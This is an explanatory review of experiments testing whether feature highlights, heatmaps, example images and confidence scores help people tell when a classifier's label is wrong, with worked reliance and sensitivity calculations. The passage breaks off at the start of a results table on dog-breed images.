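# Do explanations of a classifier's decision help people tell when it is wrong?

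## The question and how experiments measure it

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a photograph of a bird with its species. Some of its labels are wrong. Where mistakes matter, as in medicine, lending or the moderation of online comments, a person often makes the final decision and must judge which labels to trust. Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output, and a common argument for it is that explanations make this judgment easier.

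Take a moderator at a music magazine. Under a concert review a reader has written, "I would kill to see them live again", and the classifier labels the comment toxic. The moderator sees the comment, the label, and red shading over the word "kill", which contributed most to the label. If she accepts the label, the comment disappears; if she rejects it, the comment stays. Here the shading is useful. A figure of speech set off the classifier, and anyone who speaks English can see as much. (Carton, Mei and Resnick ran an experiment on toxic comments and highlighted words in 2020.)

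Experiments test whether people who see an explanation with a prediction are better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones than people who see only the prediction. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe this kind of help as the field's ultimate goal. Error detection here means accepting correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. Overreliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance is following the classifier when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. If people do this well enough, person and classifier together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

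Explanations could plausibly help people notice a classifier's errors because they show what a prediction is based on, and a person who knows the subject can judge that basis without knowing anything about the model. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) suggest that an explanation may show that the classifier has broken a basic rule of the task. They add that people can learn from an explanation when the classifier is right. For example, a child who has only seen big dogs may take a very small one for a rat. If the classifier labels the picture "dog" and highlights the parts that led to that label, the child may recognise the features of a dog and correct their own mistake.

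The same display can also mislead. Suppose a reader writes, "My father called me an idiot every day", and the classifier labels this toxic and highlights "idiot". The highlight looks sensible, but the label is wrong because the writer is reporting an insult, not making one. The classifier may also label a truly abusive comment correctly but highlight "the", and a moderator who finds that absurd may reject the correct label. People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the classifier is competent. Schemmer and colleagues predicted that explanations would help people adopt correct advice. For incorrect advice, they predicted an effect but not its direction, because they were uncertain whether explanations would help or mislead people more.

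Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no such pattern and which nobody can learn to recognise. If all of a classifier's errors were random, a person would do best to follow it always or never, depending on which of them was more accurate on average. Deciding case by case whether to follow the classifier helps only if some of its errors are systematic.

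### Kinds of explanation

A feature-based explanation shows how much each part of the input, such as a word, a region of a picture or an entry in a table, contributed to the prediction. The red shading over "kill" is one such explanation. An example-based explanation shows other cases, usually the most similar ones from the classifier's training data. The moderator might see three earlier comments that contain "I would kill to". She learns much more if the display includes their true labels, which show that human moderators judged all three harmless.

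A concept-based explanation lists properties, named in ordinary words, that the model detected and used, such as "threat" for a comment or "striped chest" for a photograph of a sparrow. A written reason is a sentence or two of prose, such as "The comment expresses a wish to kill", written by a person or a language model. Many experiments also include a confidence score, which is the classifier's own estimate of the probability that its prediction is correct. The score is directly relevant to whether someone should accept the label, even though it gives no reasons for the label, so it is an obvious alternative to an explanation.

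Several methods produce these displays. LIME, a common method for text, makes many copies of the comment with words missing, records the classifier's output for each copy and fits a weighted sum to the results. Each word's weight sets the depth of its shading. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the classifier's average output among the features. Each feature's share is its average effect on the output when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. Image heatmaps such as Grad-CAM measure how strongly each region of a late layer in a neural network affects the score of the predicted class, and colour the picture accordingly. Nearest-neighbour retrieval turns every case into a list of numbers and displays the training cases whose numbers are closest to those of the new case.

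None of these procedures uses the true label of the case in hand. LIME finds the words behind a wrong label as readily as the words behind a right one, and it finds them only approximately, since the weighted sum is a simplification of the classifier. So whatever evidence of error there is has to come from the comparison between the display and what the person already knows. (Similar cases with true labels, or a good confidence score, add some outside information.)

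### Two experimental designs

In one common design, the participant sees a comment, the classifier's label and, in some groups, an explanation, all at once, and then accepts or rejects the label. Her rate of overreliance is the share of incorrect labels she accepts, and her rate of underreliance is the share of correct labels she rejects. To isolate the effect of the explanation, the experimenter needs a prediction-only condition, in which a comparison group sees the same labels without explanations. A comparison with people who work unaided mostly measures the value of the labels.

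When a task has many classes, the accuracy of participants' final answers understates how often they noticed the classifier's errors. A participant choosing among two hundred bird species may see that the classifier's label, "song sparrow", is wrong and still pick the wrong species. This problem doesn't arise with two classes, because rejecting the wrong label leaves only the right one.

In the other design, the participant reads the comment and labels it herself, sees the classifier's label with or without an explanation, and then keeps or changes her answer. Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another developed this set-up and call it the judge-advisor system. It has become the usual choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour. Twenty collected an answer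 before the advice, and four collected a single answer (some ran both designs).

The reason for the extra step is that acceptance can be coincidence. If the moderator already thought a comment toxic, her acceptance of the label "toxic" reveals nothing about the classifier's influence on her. Schemmer and colleagues therefore discard all cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, and compute two proportions from the rest. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice:

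$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{initially wrong answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all initially wrong answers followed by right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that the person keeps against wrong advice:

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{initially right answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all initially right answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

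Both run from 0 to 1, and a person with a 1 on each would be perfect at resolving disagreements with the classifier.

In an invented example, a moderator labels 100 comments before and after seeing a classifier's advice, which is right on 80 of them. Among those 80, she is wrong at first on 20 and corrects 8 after seeing the advice, so her relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%. Among the 20 comments that the classifier gets wrong, she is right at first on 12 and keeps 9 of those answers, so her relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%. Her accuracy rises from 72% to 77%, but stays below the classifier's 80% because she rejects its advice on 12 comments where it is right and only 9 where she is right instead.

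The case also shows that the same behaviour can produce different rates of overreliance, depending on how the term is defined. If overreliance is the share of wrong predictions that she ends up accepting, hers is 11 out of 20, or 55%. This includes 8 comments on which she had made the same mistake as the classifier before she saw any advice. If it is the share of her right answers that wrong advice overturned, it is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the overturned answers by all disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong, which makes it 3 out of 32, or 9%. In their sample, ten studies score final decisions as in the first definition, ten use the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two follow a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies the technology's influence on the final decision as beneficial or harmful. Overreliance rates from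 two experiments are therefore comparable only if both count the same cases.

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking for an answer in advance has drawbacks, because it changes the task. People may cling to an answer they have just given, and earlier research suggests that working alone first reduces overreliance. The design measures influence more cleanly, but the situation is somewhat artificial, since people in many workplaces see the label from the start.

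Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 participants to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Half saw only the classifier's label, and half also saw words highlighted by LIME. Relative AI reliance, the rate at which participants switched to right advice, was 29.6% with the label alone and 38.9% with highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance, the rate at which they kept their own answer when the advice was wrong, was 71.9% and 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the label alone, participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants mostly kept their first answers, and people who do that score high on relative self-reliance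 even if they can't recognise wrong advice.

Measuring discrimination requires the switching rates after both right and wrong advice. With highlights, these were 38.9% and 30.6% respectively, a hint of better discrimination. But both rates rose, and with standard errors of about three percentage points on each, the experiment could not rule out a larger rise in switching after wrong advice.

### Measures of something else

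Researchers have also evaluated explanations by asking people to predict which label the classifier will give a comment, perhaps after studying some explanations. This tests whether people know how the classifier behaves. To detect errors, they must also know the correct label, or at least know when the classifier's label differs from it. A moderator who has learnt that the word "kill" always triggers the label can predict the output for every comment that contains it, but may still be unsure whether a particular comment is a threat. The two abilities are related, and Schemmer and colleagues mention work that links predicting a model with relying on it appropriately, but people who can do one can't necessarily do the other.

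Whether people like an explanation is an even less direct measure of whether it helps them spot errors. Casolin and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which participants often said that feature-based explanations were easier to use, but answered more accurately with example-based ones. Ratings of clarity or usefulness are evidence about the experience of using a display, which matters to designers because people ignore displays they find tiresome.

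Schemmer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, a distinction long used in research on automation. A customer may distrust her bank's adviser but still decide that following the advice is her best option. Experiments usually measure trust with questionnaires, and the answers only loosely match what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between participants' stated reliance on an AI system and how often they agreed with its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement.

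Even a perfect correlation there would not help much, because agreeing with a classifier is different from detecting its errors. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations barely changed trust (4.45 on a seven-point scale without highlights, 4.40 with them). Participants who trusted the classifier more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more of both its good and bad advice. Trust in this experiment went with a general willingness to follow the classifier, and whether that is useful or harmful depends on how good the classifier is.

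### Why accuracy can rise without better detection

Experimenters most often report the accuracy of people's final decisions, a measure included in 16 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis. But this accuracy can be higher with explanations than without them even when the explanations don't help people spot the classifier's errors, as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose that in the prediction-only condition people accept 70% of correct predictions and 40% of incorrect ones. With explanations they accept 85% and 60%. There are two classes, so a judgement is correct if the person accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the share of correct judgements without explanations is

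$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.68$$

and with explanations it is

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.76.$$

The explanations raise people's accuracy by eight points, which a paper could report as a clear benefit. But if the same people behave the same way with a classifier that is right half the time, the explanations lower their accuracy from 65% to 62.5%. The effect depends on the mix of correct and incorrect predictions because the explanations make people accept more of both, 15 points more of the correct ones and 20 points more of the incorrect ones. With these numbers, explanations improve accuracy only when the classifier is right more than about 57% of the time.

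Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two things that accuracy mixes together. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI systems. Following correct advice counts as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. The theory supposes that each prediction gives the person some impression of how good it is, that correct predictions look better on average, and that the impressions of correct and of incorrect predictions both scatter in a bell curve of the same width. The person accepts whatever looks better than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

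$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell correct from incorrect predictions. The threshold, which the theory calls response bias, is separate from d′. Lowering it raises both hits and false alarms without changing d′.

Without explanations, the rates of 70% and 40% convert to 0.52 and −0.25, so d′ is 0.78. With explanations, 85% and 60% convert to 1.04 and 0.25, and d′ is again 0.78. On this model, the explanations only lowered the threshold and did not improve error detection. An explanation that improved detection would widen the gap between the two acceptance rates, as in the last column below, where they are 80% and 30%.

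| | Prediction only | Explanation that raises agreement | Explanation that raises detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Incorrect predictions accepted | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Correct judgements, classifier right 80% of the time | 68% | 76% | 78% |
| Correct judgements, classifier right 50% of the time | 65% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.37 |

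In the row for the 80% classifier, the explanation that raises agreement looks almost as good as the one that raises detection. A person who accepted every label without reading it would be right 80% of the time, which is more often than people given either explanation.

d′ assumes equal bell curves for convenience, and other indexes are also reasonable. One is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is 30 points without explanations and 25 points with the explanations that raise agreement. This is a slight loss, whereas d′ shows no loss, and neither index shows an improvement. Readers can compute either index from the two acceptance rates but not from overall accuracy alone, so an experiment on error detection has to report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

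The problem also occurs without invented numbers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants also saw the system's separate assessment of each source, and some saw written explanations. The experimenters chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Participants who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more. Explanations made decisions more accurate, but Mishra and colleagues also attribute this gain to participants following the advice more, whether or not it was right. Because the advice was right three times out of four, following it more was enough to raise accuracy.

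Greater willingness to follow a classifier's advice can be a benefit. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from medicine, the detection of fake videos and other fields, in which the systems were right 77% of the time. When the advice contradicted a person's answer and was correct, people adopted it in only 34% of cases; when it contradicted their correct answer and was wrong, they kept their answer in 80%. An explanation that persuaded these people to follow advice more often would improve their decisions. However, the improvement would come from persuasion rather than from detecting errors, and a confident tone or a bigger font might work as well. Following more often would also make decisions worse on any set of cases where the classifier did badly, which is where people most need to detect its errors.

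### What happens when experimenters add errors

A good classifier makes few errors, so it is hard to study how people respond to them. The hotel-review classifier was right on 86% of reviews. A participant who judged 16 randomly chosen reviews would have seen about two errors, too few to estimate how she handles them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore picked the reviews so that each participant saw eight correct and eight incorrect predictions. Many experiments oversample errors in this way. This is sound for measuring acceptance rates, because experimenters compute them separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

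It does make overall accuracy hard to interpret. Participants in the hotel-review experiment ended with 53.9% correct answers in the prediction-only condition and 56.3% with highlights, on a selection where the classifier scored 50%. These figures do not describe how the same people would do with the classifier in ordinary use. For a rough idea, one can put the two reliance measures into the formula that Berger and colleagues use for the accuracy of an advised person. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone and *p* the classifier's,

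$$\text{accuracy} = hp + h(1-p)\times\text{relative self-reliance} + (1-h)p\times\text{relative AI reliance}.$$

Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own. At *p* = 50%, the formula gives 54% without highlights and 55% with them, close to what the experiment found. At the classifier's natural accuracy of 86%, the same switching rates give 64% and 68%. The apparent benefit of the highlights more than doubles, although participants are no better at spotting errors. A participant who ignored the highlights and accepted every label would have scored 50% in the experiment but would score 86% at the classifier's natural accuracy.

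The calculation assumes that people working alone are equally accurate on both kinds of review, and that they would switch at the same rates if errors were rarer. The second assumption is doubtful where participants can notice how often the classifier fails. In the hotel-review experiment they had little chance to notice, because they learnt the correct answers for only two practice reviews and weren't told the classifier's accuracy. In experiments that give feedback after every item, people who see the classifier fail half the time may become suspicious of it in a way they would not in ordinary use. Their acceptance rates would then depend on how the items were selected.

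## Highlighted words and confidence scores in text classification

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested a display much like the moderator's screen that shaded "kill" in red. They recruited participants in August 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Their classifier was a recurrent neural network, a type of model that processes text one word at a time and was common before today's language models.

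### Highlights on toxic comments

The comments came from discussion pages on Wikipedia. People disagree about what is toxic, so the researchers based the correct answers on a poll. They asked 108 workers for their personal opinion of 96 comments, with 54 people rating each one, and sorted the comments into four bands by the share of raters who found them toxic: under 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and over 75%. Another 480 people then read 48 comments each and guessed each one's band, earning a five-cent bonus for every correct guess. They were predicting how other people would react, whereas a real moderator applies a site's written rules and can usually see the conversation around a comment.

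The classifier had two networks, trained together. One picked out words from the comment, and the other predicted the band from those words alone. The highlights therefore showed the words used in the prediction, whereas LIME only estimates which words mattered. The classifier tended to pick out no words when it predicted low toxicity, so most comments it rated harmless appeared without highlights.

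Some participants saw these full highlights. Others saw only the most toxic passage, or only keywords that a simpler classifier had learnt to associate with toxicity regardless of context.

The classifier chose the right band for 86% of ordinary comments. Carton and colleagues deliberately picked comments on which it did much worse, and it was right on only 37.5% of these, judged against the 54 raters. Participants working alone were right on 54.4%. Because the classifier was wrong so often, highlights could not improve accuracy just by making people agree with it more. The instructions also warned participants that the classifier was not entirely reliable.

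| Group (80 people each) | Correct | Agreed with classifier | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label, no highlights | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no label | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Label only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Label and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
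| Label and single passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Label and keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

(Carton and colleagues call the ratings that were too low false negatives and those that were too high false positives. In every row these two figures and the correct answers add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all answers.)

Adding full highlights to the label changed accuracy by 0.1 points and agreement by 0.2 points. With four bands, as with the bird species, accuracy alone could fail to show some error detection. Agreement alone could also fail to show it if people accepted more right labels and fewer wrong ones, but that would have raised accuracy unless they also became worse at choosing a band of their own. Together, these results therefore suggest that the highlights did not improve error detection. Carton and colleagues planned a sample large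 enough for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

Seeing the label itself did not help participants tell when the classifier was wrong either. Those who saw it did better where the classifier was right and worse where it was wrong, and they were as likely to reject good advice as bad.

Highlights changed the kind of mistake people made. Among participants who saw no label, full highlights raised the share of comments rated too low from 27.6% to 35.3% (p = 0.004) and cut the share rated too high from 17.9% to 13.3% (p = 0.034). Among participants who saw the label, highlights produced the same shifts, but of only about two points each, which could be chance.

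With highlights, participants agreed less often with labels of "toxic" and more often with labels of "not toxic". A moderator who did the same would leave more abuse on the site and delete fewer harmless comments. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted text and paid too little attention to the rest. Suppose that someone writes, "Lovely work as always. Do us all a favour and don't come back", and the classifier rates it harmless and highlights nothing. The moderator then has nothing specific to check, as they would if a word such as "kill" were highlighted.

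Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the site. Moderators of a children's forum would probably rather delete a few harmless comments than miss a threat, while moderators of a political debate forum might prefer the opposite. The percentages would differ in practice, because half the comments in the experiment were toxic, compared with about a tenth in the collection they came from.

The clearest benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing the classifier's label slowed participants from about 10.2 to 11.9 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding full highlights brought the time back to about 10 seconds (p = 0.032), which would save a moderator who reads 2,000 comments a day about an hour. Carton and colleagues describe this as a lighter mental burden, but people may also have been reading less carefully, which would fit with the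 extra comments they rated too low. The researchers suggest that showing no explanation may be better when time doesn't matter, so that people have to work through their disagreements with the classifier.

Keywords did about as well as full highlights, even though they came from a different model and did not always match the classifier's prediction. This is weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because the classifier rated about half the comments harmless and all the methods then highlighted little or nothing. Carton and colleagues offer a simple reason why none of them helped. Anyone can find the rude words in a comment, and the difficulty lies in judging how other people will take them. (*BiasX* (2023) reports that written explanations, by contrast, did help people detect subtly toxic posts.)

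### Adding highlights to a confidence score

Carton and colleagues' classifier was less accurate than the people it advised, whereas in most earlier experiments the classifier was far more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. They found none with complementary performance, in which people and the classifier together are more accurate than either alone. In one experiment, people were right about 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the classifier's help, but the classifier alone was right 87% of the time.

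Bansal and colleagues chose tasks and items on which people and the classifier were about equally accurate. Their experiments had 1,626 participants. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The classifier, a version of the 2019 transformer language model RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews, and LIME supplied the highlights. The third task used 20 four-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Another version of RoBERTa got 65% of them right, compared with 67% for people in a pilot study. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for these questions, so a researcher condensed the preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote similar arguments for the wrong ones.

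In each task, one group worked without the classifier, and another saw its label with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which covered only the label for some groups and included the second-choice label for others. An "adaptive" version included the second choice only when the classifier's confidence was low. Each group had about 100 people, who learnt the correct answer after every item. The experiment measures the effect of adding an explanation to a label and score, but it can't isolate the effect of the score because no group saw a label without one.

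On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the classifier alone 84%. People who saw the classifier's label and confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights for the label were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.24). On the book reviews and law-school questions too, every group with assistance did better than people alone or the classifier alone, and no explanation significantly improved on the label and score alone. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried highlights that a researcher had picked by hand. These did no better than LIME's, so poor highlights cannot fully explain the lack of improvement.

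They then separated the items the classifier got right from those it got wrong. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw an explanation of the label did better when the classifier was right and worse when it was wrong. The beer reviews had only two possible answers, so people there accepted more correct labels and more incorrect ones. The paper concludes that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

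The results for book reviews don't fit that conclusion, because highlights improved accuracy by 5% on the reviews the classifier got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the classifier's mistakes on these reviews and learnt to rely on it less. One participant reported giving up on its advice after two wrong answers.

The breakdown also rests on very few errors. The classifier mislabelled eight reviews in each set of 50 and answered seven of the 20 law-school questions incorrectly. Because all participants in a task saw the same items, one unusual review could have shifted the result noticeably. The paper's significance tests cover overall accuracy, not this breakdown.

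One of the book reviews shows how a highlight can mislead. The review opens with praise and ends with criticism, and the classifier labels it positive with 62.7% confidence. If the display highlights only the most positive sentence, a hurried reader may stop there and agree. If it also highlights the most negative sentence, the reader has a reason to doubt the label. The adaptive version highlighted both for the half of the reviews with the lowest confidence scores, and people agreed less with those labels. But their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and the display did not flag labels that were wrong despite a high score.

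After the task, participants described how they had used the assistance. In the sample of answers that the researchers analysed, 138 people mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the classifier's reasoning. Another 29 said they used the highlights to skim the text faster, which is unlikely to help people notice the classifier's errors.

### What a confidence score can and cannot do

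In the review tasks, the classifier was right more often when its confidence score was high. It correctly labelled 24 of the 25 beer reviews with the highest confidence scores and 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted its labels for the first group and judged the second group alone, with the 82% accuracy of people working unaided, would be right on about 89% of all 50 reviews. People who saw the score were also right about 89% of the time, although this doesn't prove that they followed this strategy. Some did say that they distrusted the classifier when its score fell below a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%.

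Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, directly compared confidence scores and explanations, using tables instead of text. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the prediction of a classifier made of decision trees, and chose between the two answers if they differed.

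In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw a confidence score that told them how often the classifier was right about similar individuals, such as "correct 9 times out of 10". Without the score, people switched to the classifier's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With the score, they switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. This also held for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over before seeing the classifier's answer. But people who saw the score were no more accurate in their final answers than people who didn't.

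The second experiment replaced the score with coloured bars that showed how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down, calculated by the Shapley method that underlies SHAP. Zhang and colleagues hoped that when the classifier was uncertain, no bar would stand out and people would take this as a warning. The bars had no detectable effect on switching (p = 0.66 against the label alone), whereas the score had a clear one. The experiment shows that a score can have a much stronger effect than an explanation, but with only nine people in each group, it can't show that the explanation had none.

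Someone who favours explanations might reply that a confidence score helps only if it is calibrated and the person knows something the classifier doesn't. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels with 80% confidence are right. Neural networks' scores are often poorly calibrated, as RoBERTa's were in the review tasks. Bansal and colleagues corrected them by using a separate set of reviews to fit a curve from the raw scores to how often the labels were right. Zhang and colleagues checked their scores and found them accurate. Both studies therefore tested scores under good conditions. Scores may be much less reliable for a moderator whose users have just invented new slang.

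A confidence score can be calibrated and still not help people find errors. A classifier that is right on 84% of reviews and reports 84% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but people can't use its score to tell which labels are wrong. The score helps only if it is lower for labels that are more likely to be wrong.

The importance of the person's own knowledge follows from a short calculation. Take a group of cases with the same score and two possible answers. Let *c* be the share that the classifier gets right, *h* the share that the person gets right, and *r* the share that both get right. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The classifier is right and the person wrong in a share *c* − *r* of the cases, and the reverse is true in a share *h* − *r*. If the score is all she has to go on, she should therefore side with the classifier when

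$$c - r > h - r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > h.$$

On the 25 beer reviews with low confidence scores, the classifier was right 72% of the time. A person who is right on 82% of these reviews should keep her own answer when she and the classifier disagree. On the reviews with high confidence scores, the classifier was right 96% of the time, and she should follow it. Seeing the score can therefore improve her accuracy by helping her decide when to follow the classifier.

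In the income task, the classifier was right on 75% of the cases and participants on 65%. Participants were less accurate at every level of confidence, so the best strategy was always to follow the classifier, whatever its confidence score. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the classifier and telling those participants that it lacked this information. This made little difference, and the classifier was almost as accurate without marital status as with it (83% instead of 84% on ordinary cases).

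The reply is therefore right about the limits of confidence scores, but it gives little support to explanations. A person with no more information than the classifier will also struggle to judge whether the highlighted words make sense. An explanation would add to a score only if it helped her tell right labels from wrong ones among cases with the same score. This would matter most for confident mistakes. For example, if the classifier labels a concert review toxic with 97% confidence because of the word "kill", highlighting that word could reveal a mistake that the score could not. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, any such benefit was too small or too rare to raise overall accuracy. Explanations might help more where the scores are badly calibrated, but neither experiment tested this.

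### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the classifier was right 87% of the time. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model that adds up a weight for each word. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they were also shown the classifier's label, and 72.5% when they were shown the label and a heatmap over the ten most heavily weighted words.

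The classifier was so much better than the participants that anything that made them follow it would have improved their accuracy, so this is weaker evidence for highlighting than it seems. A sentence stating that the classifier was 87% accurate raised their accuracy to 74.6% without any highlights. Lai and Tan also tried highlighting words at random, and people still followed the label significantly more often than when they saw the label alone. They followed it in 73.4% of cases with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Lai and Tan take the difference as a sign that people got some useful information from the real highlights, but it might also mean that sensible highlights are more persuasive than random ones.

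The published figures make it possible to work out how well people with the real heatmap could tell right labels from wrong ones. Each of the 320 test reviews received five judgements, so the classifier was right in 87% of the cases that this group saw. If *a* is the share of right labels they accepted and *b* the share of wrong labels they accepted, then

$$0.87a + 0.13b = 0.787 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.87a + 0.13(1-b) = 0.725.$$

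The first equation describes how often people followed the label, and the second how often they were right. Solving them gives about 79% for *a* and 74% for *b*, so people with highlights accepted wrong labels almost as often as right ones. Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between these two rates. The difference was significant with random highlights, so real highlights don't seem to have made people better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

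Lai and Tan also found that participants followed the classifier more when the screen gave its accuracy as only 50% than when it gave no figure. The effect largely disappeared when the screen added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times". Zhang and colleagues adopted this format for their confidence scores.

The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues used the same task, also with a support vector machine. Highlights helped people accept right advice but made no significant difference to how well they resisted wrong advice. The experiment was too small to rule out a drop in that resistance, so people may simply have become more willing to follow advice, though Schemmer and colleagues argue that the drop would then have been significant.

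In the same study, advice raised people's accuracy by 2.5 points with highlights and lowered it by 1.6 points without them (p = 0.02). Part of this difference arose because the group with highlights was less accurate before seeing any advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Highlights for a language model's answers

Language models often write text instead of choosing a label. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested highlights for such answers. A model answered questions about a short passage, and 136 people judged its answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw heatmaps over the passage that showed which words had contributed to the answer, according to either integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. Others saw highlights made by people, explanations written by people or ChatGPT, or no explanation.

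Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the heatmaps, but people who trusted the system more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse. The group shown integrated gradients rated its explanations lowest and scored highest. Half the answers were wrong, so scepticism helped, and a display that people disliked may simply have made them more sceptical. Pafla and colleagues also warn that people may judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the words they would have picked themselves; a heatmap that does so can make a wrong answer look well supported.

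Mishra and colleagues tested written explanations instead of highlights in their 2026 used-car experiment, but they too reported results separately for right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515).

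## Heatmaps and similar images in picture classification

Anyone who reads English can judge whether a review is favourable, with or without highlights. But a person may see the dog in a photograph clearly and still not know whether it is a malamute. To check that label, she needs to know what malamutes look like. A heatmap doesn't show her this, because it colours the regions of the picture that contributed to the label. A display of similar training images lets her compare the dog with other malamutes.

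### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared the two kinds of display. The classifier was ResNet-34, a neural network that assigns a photograph to one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a public collection of pictures of animals, plants and household objects. It classifies about 73% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The researchers ran the experiment twice, once with 161 participants and pictures from all the classes, and once with 159 participants and pictures from only the 120 dog breeds. They recruited participants online and excluded anyone who failed a set of easy questions.

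Every participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and answered whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other four groups also saw one of these displays:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small part of the picture that keeps the score of the predicted class highest;
- a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture and knows nothing about the classifier;
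- the picture's three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class.

Before each question, every group (including the one with only the score) read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three randomly chosen photographs of it.

The researchers chose 300 unaltered photographs for each version, half with right labels and half with wrong ones. Each half was split equally among high, middling and low confidence scores, so people could not use the score to tell which labels were wrong. They had to rely on the picture, the samples and the display. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, had tested what highlights add to an informative score.

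| Shown with label and score | ImageNet: right labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels accepted | d′ | Dogs: right labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
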